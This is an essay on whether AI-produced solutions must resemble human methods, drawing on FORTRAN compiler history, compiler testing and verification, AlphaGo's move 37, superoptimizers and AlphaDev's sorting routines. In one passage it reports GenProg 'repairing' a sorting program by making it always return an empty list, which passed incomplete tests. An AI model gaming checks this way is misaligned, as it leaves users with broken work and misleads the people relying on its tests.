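# Must an AI system's solution resemble human methods to be valuable? The comparisons with compilers and with Go

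## What the dispute is about

AI systems write software, prove theorems, play games and design physical objects. Some of what they produce works even though no competent person would have produced it, and people disagree about whether that counts against it. The question comes up most often in programming. For example, an AI system submits a change to a program, the change passes every test, and the reviewer rejects it because "nobody would write it this way". A colleague answers that nobody reads compiler output either. A compiler translates code written in a programming language into instructions a machine can run, and programmers almost never look at those instructions.

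The developer Steve Troughton-Smith took the colleague's side when he called AI systems that write code "the new compilers". Reece (2026), in *Read the code*, quotes him and objects that compilers are deterministic and make no decisions about an app's design. The colleague's answer has a historical basis, since skilled programmers distrusted compilers in the 1950s and later accepted them. People on this side often add a second precedent from the board game Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that experts first took for a mistake, and it went on to win.

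### Specification and checker

The reviewer and the colleague agree that the change "works", but the meaning of that word is not straightforward. A specification states what a solution must do, so that someone can judge the solution against it. A checker is whatever is used to decide whether the solution meets the specification, such as a test suite, the result of a game, a proof-checking program or a human reviewer.

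A program can pass its tests without doing its intended task. A sorting program, for example, must put its output in ascending order and include exactly the numbers it was given, so 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs wrote tests for only the first requirement when they evaluated GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by varying them at random and keeping the variants that pass the most tests. GenProg changed the faulty sorting program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

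Anyone who read the repaired program would have seen the problem in seconds, which supports the reviewer. But a second test comparing the input numbers with the output numbers would also have caught it, and would work equally well on a program no one could understand. The colleague can fairly say that the fault lay in the checker. Still, tests can try only a finite number of the lists that the specification covers.

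### Resemblance and value

"Resembling human methods" can mean at least three things. A solution can produce the same kind of result as a person's, reach that result by the same steps, or follow the same standards of style, such as the usual names, layout and idioms of a programming language.

A solution's result and the steps that produce it can vary independently. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) shows a compiler taking a function that adds two numbers in a roundabout way, with a loop, and turning the loop into a plain x + y. The result is the same for every input, but the steps are quite different. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a complaint about the steps themselves, made after massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody disputed that the machine had won, but researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into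 their programs protested that "it was not how people played chess".

The comparisons with compilers and Go are also about steps and don't have much to do with style. A compiled program uses unfamiliar instructions to do what its author wanted, and move 37 was an unfamiliar step towards winning, which every Go player wants. The reviewer's comment that "nobody would write it this way" could be about steps or style, and the difference matters because steps and style bear on different kinds of value.

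Checkers usually measure performance on the task, such as tests passed, seconds taken or games won. Reliability outside the tested conditions is harder to check. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which three leading AI models of the time translated a function that adds one to a whole number from C into Python. All three gave the same short answer. The two versions agree for ordinary numbers. For the largest number that the C version can hold, Python returns a larger number, while C leaves the behaviour undefined, so the program might wrap round, crash or do something else. The translation looks exactly like what a person would write, so resemblance to human work does not guarantee reliability either.

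Maintainability is how easily people or later programs can understand, correct and extend a piece of software. Software can perform well and still be surprisingly hard to maintain. According to the trade publication LeadDev, a study by the evaluation organisation METR found that project maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that passed a popular automated test, depending on the model.

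The dispute is also about what people come to understand by working on the code. As threedots.tech points out, someone who writes code by hand learns how it works and meets awkward cases on the way, whereas someone who receives it from an AI system has to rebuild that knowledge afterwards. Osmani adds that review is one way a team shares knowledge of its own system, and that code nobody can explain becomes a burden when it fails and someone has to respond. Reece reads everything because he finds it hard to imagine improving an app without having its basic architecture in his head.

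Much of the dispute is probably between people who are addressing different questions. One can consistently hold that a program's style has no effect on how fast it runs but a large effect on how much it costs to maintain for ten years. Someone who will run a program once and delete it can ignore the maintenance cost.

### Turing and Dijkstra

The general point is older than both precedents. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He then raised an objection to his own test. A person pretending to be a machine would do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. The test may be just as unfair to a machine, which could do something that deserves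 to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does".

Turing considered the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from a person. He called it very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine manages to play the imitation game well anyway. Resembling a person is therefore enough for a favourable verdict, but a machine that failed the game might still think. The game tests for resemblance only in the answers, because the interrogator never sees the steps that produce them. Turing at first wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, before he narrowed the field to digital computers.

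In *The threats to computing science*, a lecture in Austin, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) dismissed Turing's question of whether machines can think as about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine gets through the water, and whether to call that swimming is a matter of words. People now quote the line to defend machines that do things their own way. It supports the view that a machine need not follow human steps, but it has no bearing on whether the crew can repair the submarine. Dijkstra cared a great deal about whether people could understand their own programs, so his views are poor support for using code that nobody can follow. In the same lecture he names "not getting lost in the complexities of our own making" as the key challenge for his field, and he mocks programmers who enjoy not quite understanding what they are doing.

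### The two precedents as arguments

People usually mention compilers and move 37 in a sentence, without explaining the reasoning. The argument from compilers goes roughly as follows. Programmers in the 1950s called the machine instructions that a compiler produces the "object program."

- **C1.** Skilled programmers distrusted compilers, because they expected object programs to be worse than their own hand-written instructions and disliked giving up control.
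- **C2.** The object programs nevertheless behaved as the meaning of the source code required, a property that programmers now call semantic preservation, and they ran fast enough.
- **C3.** Programmers therefore stopped reading object programs, and lost nothing they needed by it.
- **C4.** AI-written code stands to the request behind it as an object program stands to its source code.
- **Conclusion.** AI-written code that does what the request asked is no worse for looking unlike a person's code, and nobody needs to read it.

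Rickard likens developers' current complaints that AI-written code is buggy, slow and out of their control to the arguments made against compilers from the 1950s to the 1970s. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, says the present debate is "of exactly the same shape". But the objections he describes were mainly about efficiency and control, which suggests a small mismatch. Timing the code can settle an objection about efficiency. "Nobody would write it this way" is a different complaint, and the success of compilers answers it only indirectly. The argument depends mostly on C4, the premise that Reece and Trail of Bits deny.

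The argument from move 37 has a different target:

- **G1.** Experts took the move for a mistake because no strong player would have chosen it.
- **G2.** The move was good.
- **G3.** So the judgement "no expert would do this" can be wrong, even in a subject that experts know extremely well.
- **G4.** Other kinds of work are like Go in the respects that matter: expert habit leaves good solutions out, and results show afterwards which unfamiliar solutions were good.
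- **Conclusion.** That no competent person would have chosen a solution is no reason to reject it.

If it succeeds, this argument shows more than the argument from compilers. Compilers suggest that an unfamiliar solution can be harmless, while move 37 suggests that it can be better than anything people would have tried. But the step from G3 to the conclusion needs more support. Move 37 proves only that good surprises are possible. A reviewer looking at strange code wants to know how often such code turns out well, and one famous move cannot show that, particularly when nobody remembers the strange moves of programs that lost. G2 also needs its own support, since winning a game does not show that each move in it was good.

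### The case for convention

The reviewer has an argument too, and it is at least as good:

- **N1.** The specification and the checker for practical work nearly always leave out some of what the solution must do.
- **N2.** People with experience of the work meet many of the missing requirements by habit, often without having written them down.
- **N3.** A solution that departs from their habits is therefore likelier than a conventional one to break a requirement that no test covers.
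- **Conclusion.** Departure from convention is evidence of a fault, and whoever proposes the solution owes an explanation.

This is compatible with G3. Evidence of a fault can be worth having even if it can mislead, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much weight to give it.

There is plenty of support for N1 and N2. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues infer the rules that a real system's code must obey from the code itself, because those rules are often undocumented. If thousands of places in a program do something one way and a single place does it differently, the exception is probably an error, and a tool can flag it without knowing the rule in advance. ezyang (2025) points out that whether a defensive check is necessary can depend on a condition that holds across the whole system, which a reviewer has to know about. In the forum thread *Rethinking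 the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to a software project discusses two text functions that conflicted with a constraint from a December 2023 discussion he had never seen. He thinks they would have been rejected whether he had spent an hour writing them by hand or five minutes with an AI system, since he didn't know about the constraint in either case.

Experts are sometimes right when they say "nobody would do this." Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. An evolutionary program searched for layouts, using a standard geological criterion to score them, and found some with very high scores. But an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that no one with any experience of seismic data could accept. The criterion left out things that geologists knew but had never thought to state.

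The most detailed case comes from Trail of Bits. Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one project into another, crashed for a user. He asked the AI model Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly. In Python this is risky, because too many nested calls exhaust the memory set aside for them. Claude rewrote the function as a loop, which stopped the crash, but the tool's output was now empty. With the inputs it received, the original function could never call itself more than a few times, though this was not obvious from the code. The actual cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in a capital letter.

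This is good evidence for N1 and N2 but only weak evidence for N3. Claude's patch followed ordinary caution about Python, and the tool's author, who reviewed it, at first found the diagnosis plausible. The original code looked suspicious but was correct, and running the existing tests exposed the fault in the patch.

For N3 there are at least some numbers. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, studied 8,296 bug fixes in ten projects written in the language Java. They used a statistical model of each project's existing code to measure how surprising each line was:

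$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(t_i \mid h_i)$$

Here N is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in the line, and P is the probability the model gives each token in its context. One extra bit of H means that the tokens are, on average, half as probable. Lines that programmers later removed in a bug fix scored 0.80 to 0.84 bits higher than other lines. The gap was 1.67 to 1.80 bits for fixes that removed at most two lines, where the removed lines were more likely to be the faulty ones. In one typical case, a programmer had called a method named setSuccess where the rest of the file used trySuccess, and the fix restored the usual pattern.

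N3 is true of these projects, but the effect is modest. The gap was 0.26 standard deviations across all fixes and 0.56 for the smallest fixes. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random faulty line would look stranger than a random sound one about 57 per cent of the time across all fixes and 65 per cent for the smallest, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Faulty lines were also rare, about 88,000 against 58 million unchanged ones, so even a line with twice the average risk would almost certainly be fine. Ray and colleagues give exceptions in both directions. In one, a programmer copied a line and forgot to change a variable's name, but the wrong line looked normal because it already appeared elsewhere in the code. In another, a new logging statement looked odd but was harmless.

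People wrote all this code before 2015. When a person departs from the usual pattern, it is probably because he forgot something or did not know it. A program that searches through millions of possibilities departs from the pattern because it never had the habit of following it, so how well unusual code predicts faults has to be tested separately for such programs.

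## The first FORTRAN compiler and its surprising output

IBM released the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957 for the 704, a large computer for scientific and engineering work. Programmers wrote formulas and loops in a notation close to algebra, and the compiler turned them into the 704's own instructions. A few simpler compilers were already running, but FORTRAN was the first designed to produce programs as fast as hand-written ones. People who cite compilers as a precedent for AI-written code usually have FORTRAN in mind. Much of the detail comes from John Backus, who led the project, so it may favor the team, though he is candid about their missed deadlines and bad predictions.

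### Why programmers expected slow programs

In the early 1950s nearly all programmers wrote machine instructions themselves, at best using short names in place of numeric codes. Several "automatic programming" systems were designed to do part of this work, but as Backus recounts in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. Programmers had seen this slowdown and knew from their own work how hard it was to organise loops and addresses well, so they concluded that no machine could write an efficient program.

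The slowness arose because computers of the time had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers stored as a string of digits plus a scale factor. Every such addition or multiplication needed a subroutine. The systems spent most of their time in these subroutines, which hid their inefficiency at everything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hand-written program spends 90 seconds on floating-point work and 10 on loops and addresses. A system that takes three times as long on loops and addresses needs 120 seconds instead of 100, which is tolerable. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, and Backus writes that inefficiencies could no longer be hidden. In the example, the hand-written program would now take 19 seconds and the inefficient one 39.

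Programmers had also heard too many promises. Some promoters claimed that their systems had almost human abilities to understand what a user wanted, when the systems actually did clerical tasks, awkwardly and with many exceptions. Backus, in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, compares these promoters to sellers of snake oil. His own team was not much more careful. In a November 1954 report, it predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and that its programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones, a claim he later admitted rested more on faith than on knowledge. The team told prospective customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, but it took more than two years. In a 1978 talk, published as *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus called the customers' scepticism "not really unreasonable".

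The team believed that if FORTRAN's first object programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, acceptance would be "in serious danger". Cost alone does not quite explain this. By Backus's estimate, programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the machine, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the total cost. At a centre where running finished programs made up the other quarter, doubling the running time would have added 25 per cent to the total, which a saving of a third on programming and debugging would have offset. But the main customers for the 704 were aerospace companies with very large calculations, for which running time presumably mattered more. These customers also expected the compiler to be slow, and a slow first release would have confirmed that expectation.

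### Loops, arrays and index registers

The team therefore put most of its effort into the speed of the object programs, and the hardest part was the treatment of arrays. An array is a table of numbers under one name, so that A(3,7) means the entry in row 3 and column 7 of table A. The computer's memory is a single line of numbered cells, and FORTRAN stored a table in it one column after another. For a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, the position of A(I,J), counted from the first entry, is

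$$p(I,J) = (I-1) + 100\,(J-1)$$

The obvious translation recalculates this every time the program refers to A(I,J), so a program that goes through the whole table once does 10,000 multiplications just to find the entries. A good programmer would notice that the next entry down a column is one cell further on and the next entry along a row is 100 cells further on, and would add 1 or 100 to the previous position. Moving from the end of one row to the start of the next is also a constant step, 9,899 cells back, so the programmer would need no multiplications.

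This shortcut works only if I and J change by fixed amounts, and the compiler had to determine from the program whether they did. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller, who wrote this part of the compiler, decided that tracking every way a subscript might change was impractical. They had the compiler look only for DO statements, which repeat a section of a program while a counter rises in equal steps. If a DO statement controlled the subscripts, the compiler used the shortcut. Otherwise, the object program calculated the position from scratch. Even with this simplification, the number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of subscripts, which was a main reason FORTRAN allowed no more than three.

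Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, the paper that presented the compiler in 1957, give the general rule. Take a reference such as A(2I+1, 4J+3, 6K+5) in an array whose first two dimensions are $d_I$ and $d_J$. When a DO statement raises K by n, the position moves by

$$6\,d_I\,d_J\,n$$

cells, so with dimensions of 10 and 10, raising K by one moves it 600 cells. The compiler could usually work out such step sizes in advance. The 1, 3 and 5 cost nothing, since the compiler built them into the instruction's fixed address.

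So far, a good programmer would have done the same by hand. But the compiler also recognised when nested loops over rows and columns visited every cell in order. It could then treat the 100 by 100 table as a single run through 10,000 neighbouring cells, without the row-and-column bookkeeping the programmer had in mind.

The compiler also moved instructions to unexpected places. If an inner loop started J at 1 each time the program entered it, the compiler usually put the instruction that set J at the end of the loop, rather than at the start, where someone reading the object program would look for it. The program then restored J on leaving the loop, ready for the next time. If the programmer had written a jump out of the inner loop into the outer one, the compiler had to add instructions after the jump to restore J there too, although no statement in the source program called for them.

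The last difficulty was that the 704 had only three index registers. An index register holds a number that the machine combines with the address in an instruction, so the same instruction can reach a different array entry on each pass through a loop. Nelson and Ziller found it hard to allocate the three registers well while also improving the loops, so Backus suggested that they write for an imaginary 704 with as many registers as they liked and let later stages of the compiler reduce the number.

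Lois Haibt wrote the first of these stages. It simulated the program running, choosing at random at each branch, to estimate how often each part would run. Sheldon Best's stage then handled the busiest parts first and moved the saving and reloading of registers into parts that seldom ran. When the program needed a fourth register, the compiler looked ahead to determine which of the three registers in use was best to give up.

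### The team's surprise

In the late summer of 1956 the team began to see fragments of object programs. Backus recalls that they were "often astonished" by changes that made the programs efficient but that they "would not have thought to make as programmers" themselves. Some jumps matched no statement in the source. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and several widely separated groups of them in another. The compiler would rearrange a large part of a program to save a single instruction. In the 1978 talk Backus added that the team sometimes suspected an error, then realised after careful study that the program was correct.

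He qualifies the story in a parenthesis that people who retell it tend to leave out. Nelson or Ziller could work out how the indexing worked, and Peter Sheridan, who had written the part of the compiler that handled formulas, could explain how an expression had changed beyond recognition. Best went back to MIT before his stage was fully debugged, but Richard Goldberg and David Sayre, who had studied and diagrammed it to finish the debugging, could explain what it did.

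Backus gives a slightly different impression in the talk, where he says that many changes surprised even the people who wrote the part of the compiler that made them. The two accounts are consistent if these people were surprised at first and could explain the changes after some study. They had chosen every kind of transformation and knew why each was valid, but they probably had not foreseen how the transformations would combine in a particular program. Backus and his colleagues similarly describe the single run through memory as the logical result of a general analysis, not something found by experiment. In this respect the FORTRAN compiler differs from superoptimizers, which find short or fast instruction sequences by search.

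Some of the output seemed strange because the compiler was more thorough than a programmer would have been. The 1954 report had predicted that FORTRAN might apply long, complex techniques that a human coder would have "neither the time nor inclination" to use. A programmer could have worked out the best use of three registers across a thousand instructions, but few would have thought it worth the trouble.

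### The 1957 trial

Backus and colleagues describe one programmer's experience with the compiler. After a one-day course and some more time with the manual, he wrote a program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. He estimated that coding the same job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the result would not have run noticeably faster.

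This is weak evidence about productivity. The paper itself warns that a single case seldom gives a good measure of a system, particularly when the people who built the system picked the case. The three days and the comparison of speeds are also one man's guess, because nobody wrote the program by hand. Backus later gave better figures in *Automatic Programming*, a 1958 report, citing the records of the Service Bureau Corporation, a firm that did a lot of contract programming. Each debugged instruction cost the firm about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with hand coding, for programs of about the same length. He adds that users had found the speeds about equal.

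In the trial, the programmer's first run gave wrong results. He studied the printed output and found the fault in a FORTRAN statement he had written, without tracing the machine's instructions or inspecting its memory. He changed the statement and compiled again, and the program was correct without his having to read the 1,000 instructions. Backus and colleagues present this as the general method. The programmer is responsible for the FORTRAN program, and a separate procedure deals with compiler faults. This division works only if compiler faults are rare enough that a programmer can reasonably check his own work first.

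### The popular story and the record

Haldar's history adds professional pride to the objections about efficiency and control, and it ends with FORTRAN proving the sceptics wrong. Sources from the period support its account of the efficiency objection. Customers doubted most that the object programs would be fast. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors Research when FORTRAN arrived, says that people there expected it to be easier to learn and read, and that the "big unknown" was how much computer time it would take to translate and run the programs.

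There is some evidence for pride too. Backus describes a "priesthood" of programmers who thought their skills too mysterious for ordinary people and treated plans to make programming accessible to more people with "hostility and derision", though he calls his impressions of the period "definitely biased". His main example is that other programmers almost entirely ignored a compiler for algebraic formulas that Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by 1954. But that compiler slowed programs down about tenfold, partly because it began on a machine with only 1,024 storage cells. Programmers who cared about speed therefore had a good reason to ignore it, whether or not they were also guarding their status.

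The early objections had little to do with strange output, because in 1954 nobody had seen a fast object program from a compiler. When people did later remark on the strangeness, they mostly found it entertaining. Ryckman recalls that in 1957 it was "great sport" to read through an object program "and either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". Those readers also had practical reasons for suspicion, because the early compiler made many translation errors. A member of Backus's team collected telegrams, letters and phone calls about faults from all over the country, and the team sent correction cards to every installation until late that summer.

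None of this held FORTRAN back for long. By the end of 1957, eight months after delivery, it accounted for 40 per cent of the load on General Motors' 704. In *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, a manager who had been a sceptic asked Backus why a "skeptical if not hostile audience" had accepted FORTRAN so fast, and Backus answered that the reason was mainly economic. Ryckman's figures support this answer. Programming and coding took between a fifth and a tenth of the former effort, and the total cost of a typical job, including computer time, fell by a factor of two and a half.

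Later accounts exaggerate some details. Haldar writes that about 50 FORTRAN statements could replace 1,000 instructions. That matches the 1957 trial, but Backus's 1958 figures give an average of seven instructions per statement, so 1,000 instructions would take about 140 statements. Haldar also reports that FORTRAN was producing over half of all the code on IBM computers in 1958, but Backus's estimate covered only the 704, and about 66 of those machines were then equipped for FORTRAN.

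Backus's account conflicts with Haldar's claim that compilers' optimisation improved quickly after FORTRAN. Backus says that no other compiler matched FORTRAN's treatment of loops and arrays until the middle or late 1960s, and that even IBM's own successor, FORTRAN IV, produced worse object programs than FORTRAN II. A programmer in 1962 who doubted that the average compiler produced fast code may well have been right.

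Such programmers found further support in business computing, where Backus thought in 1958 that efficient translation was both more necessary and harder to achieve. Haldar cites a 1965 briefing for managers in which the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled programmer could still beat a compiler for COBOL, the main business language, but asked how many such programmers an average installation had, or needed. This is again an argument from cost, since the expert's program would be better, but perhaps not by enough to justify his salary.

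So premise C1 of the argument from compilers holds for efficiency, and to some extent for control. But FORTRAN refuted a prediction about speed. To defend odd-looking AI code by this comparison, one would need evidence that programmers rejected fast, correct object programs because they looked odd and later realized they were wrong, and the record contains little sign of that. Premise C3, that programmers stopped reading object programs and lost nothing by it, did not hold at first. People at General Motors were still reading them, and finding mistakes, after they had begun to rely on the compiler.

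### What trust in compilers rests on now

Programmers today have much better grounds for leaving object programs unread than they had in 1957. What they want from a compiler, speed aside, is semantic preservation, which one can state exactly. Write S for a source program, C for the object program that the compiler makes from it, and Beh for the set of things a program may do that someone outside it could observe, such as what it prints and whether it ever stops. Then, provided that S has no undefined behaviour,

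$$\mathrm{Beh}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(S)$$

In words, the object program does only what the meaning of the source program allows. The two sets need not be equal, because a language like C sometimes lets the compiler choose, for example, which part of an expression to evaluate first. The condition doesn't limit the steps the object program takes, so a program that restores J at the end of a loop satisfies it as well as one that sets J at the start.

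The condition has limits. It does not cover speed, and it guarantees nothing when the source program has undefined behaviour, as in Trail of Bits' example of adding one to the largest number that C can hold. A compiler that meets the condition also preserves mistakes in the source program, which is why the programmer in the 1957 trial got wrong results from a compiler that had worked correctly. The condition also requires a source language with an exact meaning, and the ordinary-language instructions given to a coding agent generally lack one.

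No one can confirm that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs by reading its object programs one at a time, so trust depends on other evidence, the oldest kind being wide use. When thousands of people run the same compiler, they find many of its faults, and each correction can be shared with everyone, as with the cards that Backus's team sent out. But users notice a wrong result only if they have some idea of the right one, and they usually suspect their own program first. Wide use therefore exposes faults that stop a program or spoil common operations, but often misses those that arise from a rare combination of features and give wrong results without warning.

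Random testing found many such faults that had gone unnoticed despite wide use. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a program the team built to write random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and also silently produced wrong object code. These included GCC and LLVM, which much of the world's software depends on.

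The method works without anyone knowing what a random program should print. *Paper Reading* (2022) describes a test harness that compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares their output. If a program prints 17 when compiled with two of the compilers and 42 with a third, at least one compiler is wrong. This holds only if the program has a single correct output, so Csmith avoids the parts of C whose behaviour the language leaves undefined or unspecified. No one judges whether the object code looks reasonable, so unusual but correct code passes.

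The comparison cannot catch an error that all the compilers share, or one in a feature of C that the random programs never use, so a compiler may still have such bugs after the tests stop finding any. It is also hard to judge from the figure of 325 how dangerous the bugs were. Some made the compiler crash, which a user would at least notice, and a bug triggered by a strange random program may never affect a program that a person would write.

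A formal proof can go further, because it covers every program within its scope instead of a sample. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof of semantic preservation. Yang and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers, and the post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their results. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle end, but CompCert had none there. The middle end is the part that transforms and improves a program between reading it and writing out machine instructions. As of early 2011, about six years of processor time had produced no wrong-code error in the version of CompCert then under development. The middle end makes most of the changes that would have startled Backus's team, so this is impressive support for relying on a proof instead of on familiar-looking code.

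The words "middle end" and "under development" limit the claim, though. If every compiler in the study silently produced wrong code at some point, then so did an earlier version of CompCert, and the errors must have been outside the middle end, in parts the proof did not cover. Even a complete proof would only relate a mathematical description of C to a mathematical description of the machine's instructions. Either description could be inaccurate, and the processor itself could be faulty. The proof also starts from the source program, so it does not rule out that the programmer wrote the wrong program.

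## Machine code found by search

The FORTRAN team could explain their compiler's surprising output because they had chosen its transformations. A superoptimizer tries one instruction sequence after another, rather than applying chosen transformations, and keeps what works. It can therefore find a sequence that nobody had a reason to choose.

### Massalin's superoptimizer

The name "superoptimizer" comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer*, a 1987 paper about a search program for the Motorola 68020 processor. The user supplies a short machine-code program, and the superoptimizer looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that does the same job. It tries every single instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, and stops at the first match.

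The difficulty is deciding whether a candidate does the same job as the original. Massalin's first version derived a logical formula for each candidate's output and compared it with the original's formula. This was conclusive but slow, at about 40 candidates per second, and could reach programs of only three instructions. The later version tested 50,000 candidates per second by running each one on a few numbers. For a function that reports a number's sign, it began with -1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any candidate that always gives the same answer or returns its input. Candidates that passed then had to give the right answer for every whole number from -1024 to 1024.

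Massalin checked the sequences that passed the tests by reading them, which was feasible because they had at most 13 instructions. This manual check had not yet turned up a wrong one. Cox (2008) notes in *Superoptimizer* that passing the tests does not guarantee that a sequence is right, but that a person can check it by analysis.

### A sign function without comparisons

The sign function returns -1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to the right answer, which takes eight instructions on the 68020, or six for a clever programmer. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

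It uses two registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. Register d0 holds the number x, and d1 can hold any value. It also uses the carry, a bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction has to borrow.

| Instruction | What it does | x = -5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0,d0 | doubles d0 | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| subx d1,d1 | subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = -1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
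| negx d0 | replaces d0 with 0 - d0 - carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| addx d1,d1 | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = -1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The processor stores a negative number with a 1 in its top bit, and doubling the number moves that bit into the carry. Subx then sets d1 to -1 if the carry is 1 and to 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before. Negx is there only to set the carry, since subtracting anything except zero from zero requires a borrow. A reviewer would probably object to both instructions, because subtracting a register from itself looks like a roundabout way to write zero, and the program never uses the number that negx leaves in d0.

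The number most likely to break this program is the lowest that a 32-bit register can hold, -2,147,483,648. Doubling it leaves d0 at zero, as if x had been zero. The answer is still -1 because subx leaves the carry at 1 and negx subtracts that carry too, so it still has to borrow. Massalin's tests didn't cover this number because they stopped at -1024, but working through the four instructions by hand confirms the result.

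Massalin called the logic of such programs "really convoluted" but learned from them. Some sequences recurred, including the add and subx pair that extracts a number's sign, and Massalin hoped to list them for programmers to reuse. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992), Granlund and Kenner brought the technique to a widely used compiler.

The main limit was size. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and a 12-instruction program took several hours to find.

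### AlphaDev's sorting game

AlphaDev uses a neural network to decide which sequences of instructions are worth trying. DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, applied it to sorting very short lists. General sorting programs split a long list into pieces and sort the small pieces with special routines, which therefore run extremely often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as a one-player game in which each move adds an instruction to the program. The network takes as input the program so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory, and estimates which instructions are promising and how well the game will end. A search uses these estimates to choose the next move. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program.

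The score combines correctness and speed. To check correctness, the system runs the program on test lists and compares the outputs with the sorted lists. For speed, it either penalises length or measures running time. Length is a good substitute for running time when a program has no branches, the points where it jumps to different instructions depending on the data. Mankowitz and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 or more between the two for programs without branches. But a routine that accepts any list of up to five numbers needs branches, and there the correlation was -0.68, so shorter programs tended to be slower. For routines of this kind, they had AlphaDev optimise measured running time.

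AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, against 18 for the best human benchmark, and five numbers in 42 against 46. For four numbers it matched the benchmark at 28. Part of the saving came from what the team calls the swap move. At one point in the usual method, the program computes the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step has already put B and C in order. One of the three is then redundant:

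$$B \le C \;\Rightarrow\; \min(A,B,C) = \min(A,B)$$

The copy move works the same way in a routine for eight numbers. Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can compute min(A, C) instead of min(A, C, D). Each move saves one instruction every time it applies.

Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, shows that the swap move deletes an instruction copying a value into the register that will supply the smallest number. The program uses that copy only when A is the smallest of the three, and in that case the register already holds A. She writes that the line appears to do something but does nothing, and she is not surprised that this went unnoticed for decades.

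DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), compares these discoveries with AlphaGo's move 37 and describes a step that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". The comparison is fair in that both were surprising, but a line of algebra proves that the swap move is correct, and no one can do that for a move in the middle of a Go game.

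Reading the code was less reliable than the algebra. Justine, who writes a C library, translated DeepMind's published listing of 13 instructions and named it move37. When she ran it on the list 3, 1, 2, it returned 2, 1, 3. She concluded that the listing works only if the last two numbers are already in order. But 1 and 2 were in order, so her explanation must be wrong, and either the listing or her translation must contain a mistake. Her full 17-instruction version sorts correctly.

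### The speed-ups

DeepMind reported improvements of up to 70 per cent for lists of five numbers and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000. The results varied with the processor and the type of number. The table gives the change in running time for whole numbers on two processors and for floating-point numbers on one of them.

| Length of list | Whole numbers, Intel Skylake | Whole numbers, ARMv8 | Floating-point, Intel Skylake |
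|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | -55% | -51% | -61% |
| 5 | -71% | -61% | -71% |
| 16 | -9% | -5% | +2% |
| 1,024 | -2.8% | -2.6% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | -1.0% | -1.7% | +1.2% |

The large speedups on short lists cannot come mainly from the swap move, because removing one instruction in 18 would not halve the running time. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the absence of branches. The old library code used ordinary "if" statements, which compilers tended to turn into jumps. Branch-free sorting was already well known, and the 18-instruction human benchmark used it. So most of the improvement probably came from putting a known technique into the library, and only a little from the swap move, which had looked like a mistake.

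Independent tests gave mixed results. Justine's own sorting program handled 255 megabytes per second with AlphaDev's routines and 275 without them. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) report that a standard sorting method ran 1.5 times as fast with the routines, but this was on lists that were already sorted.

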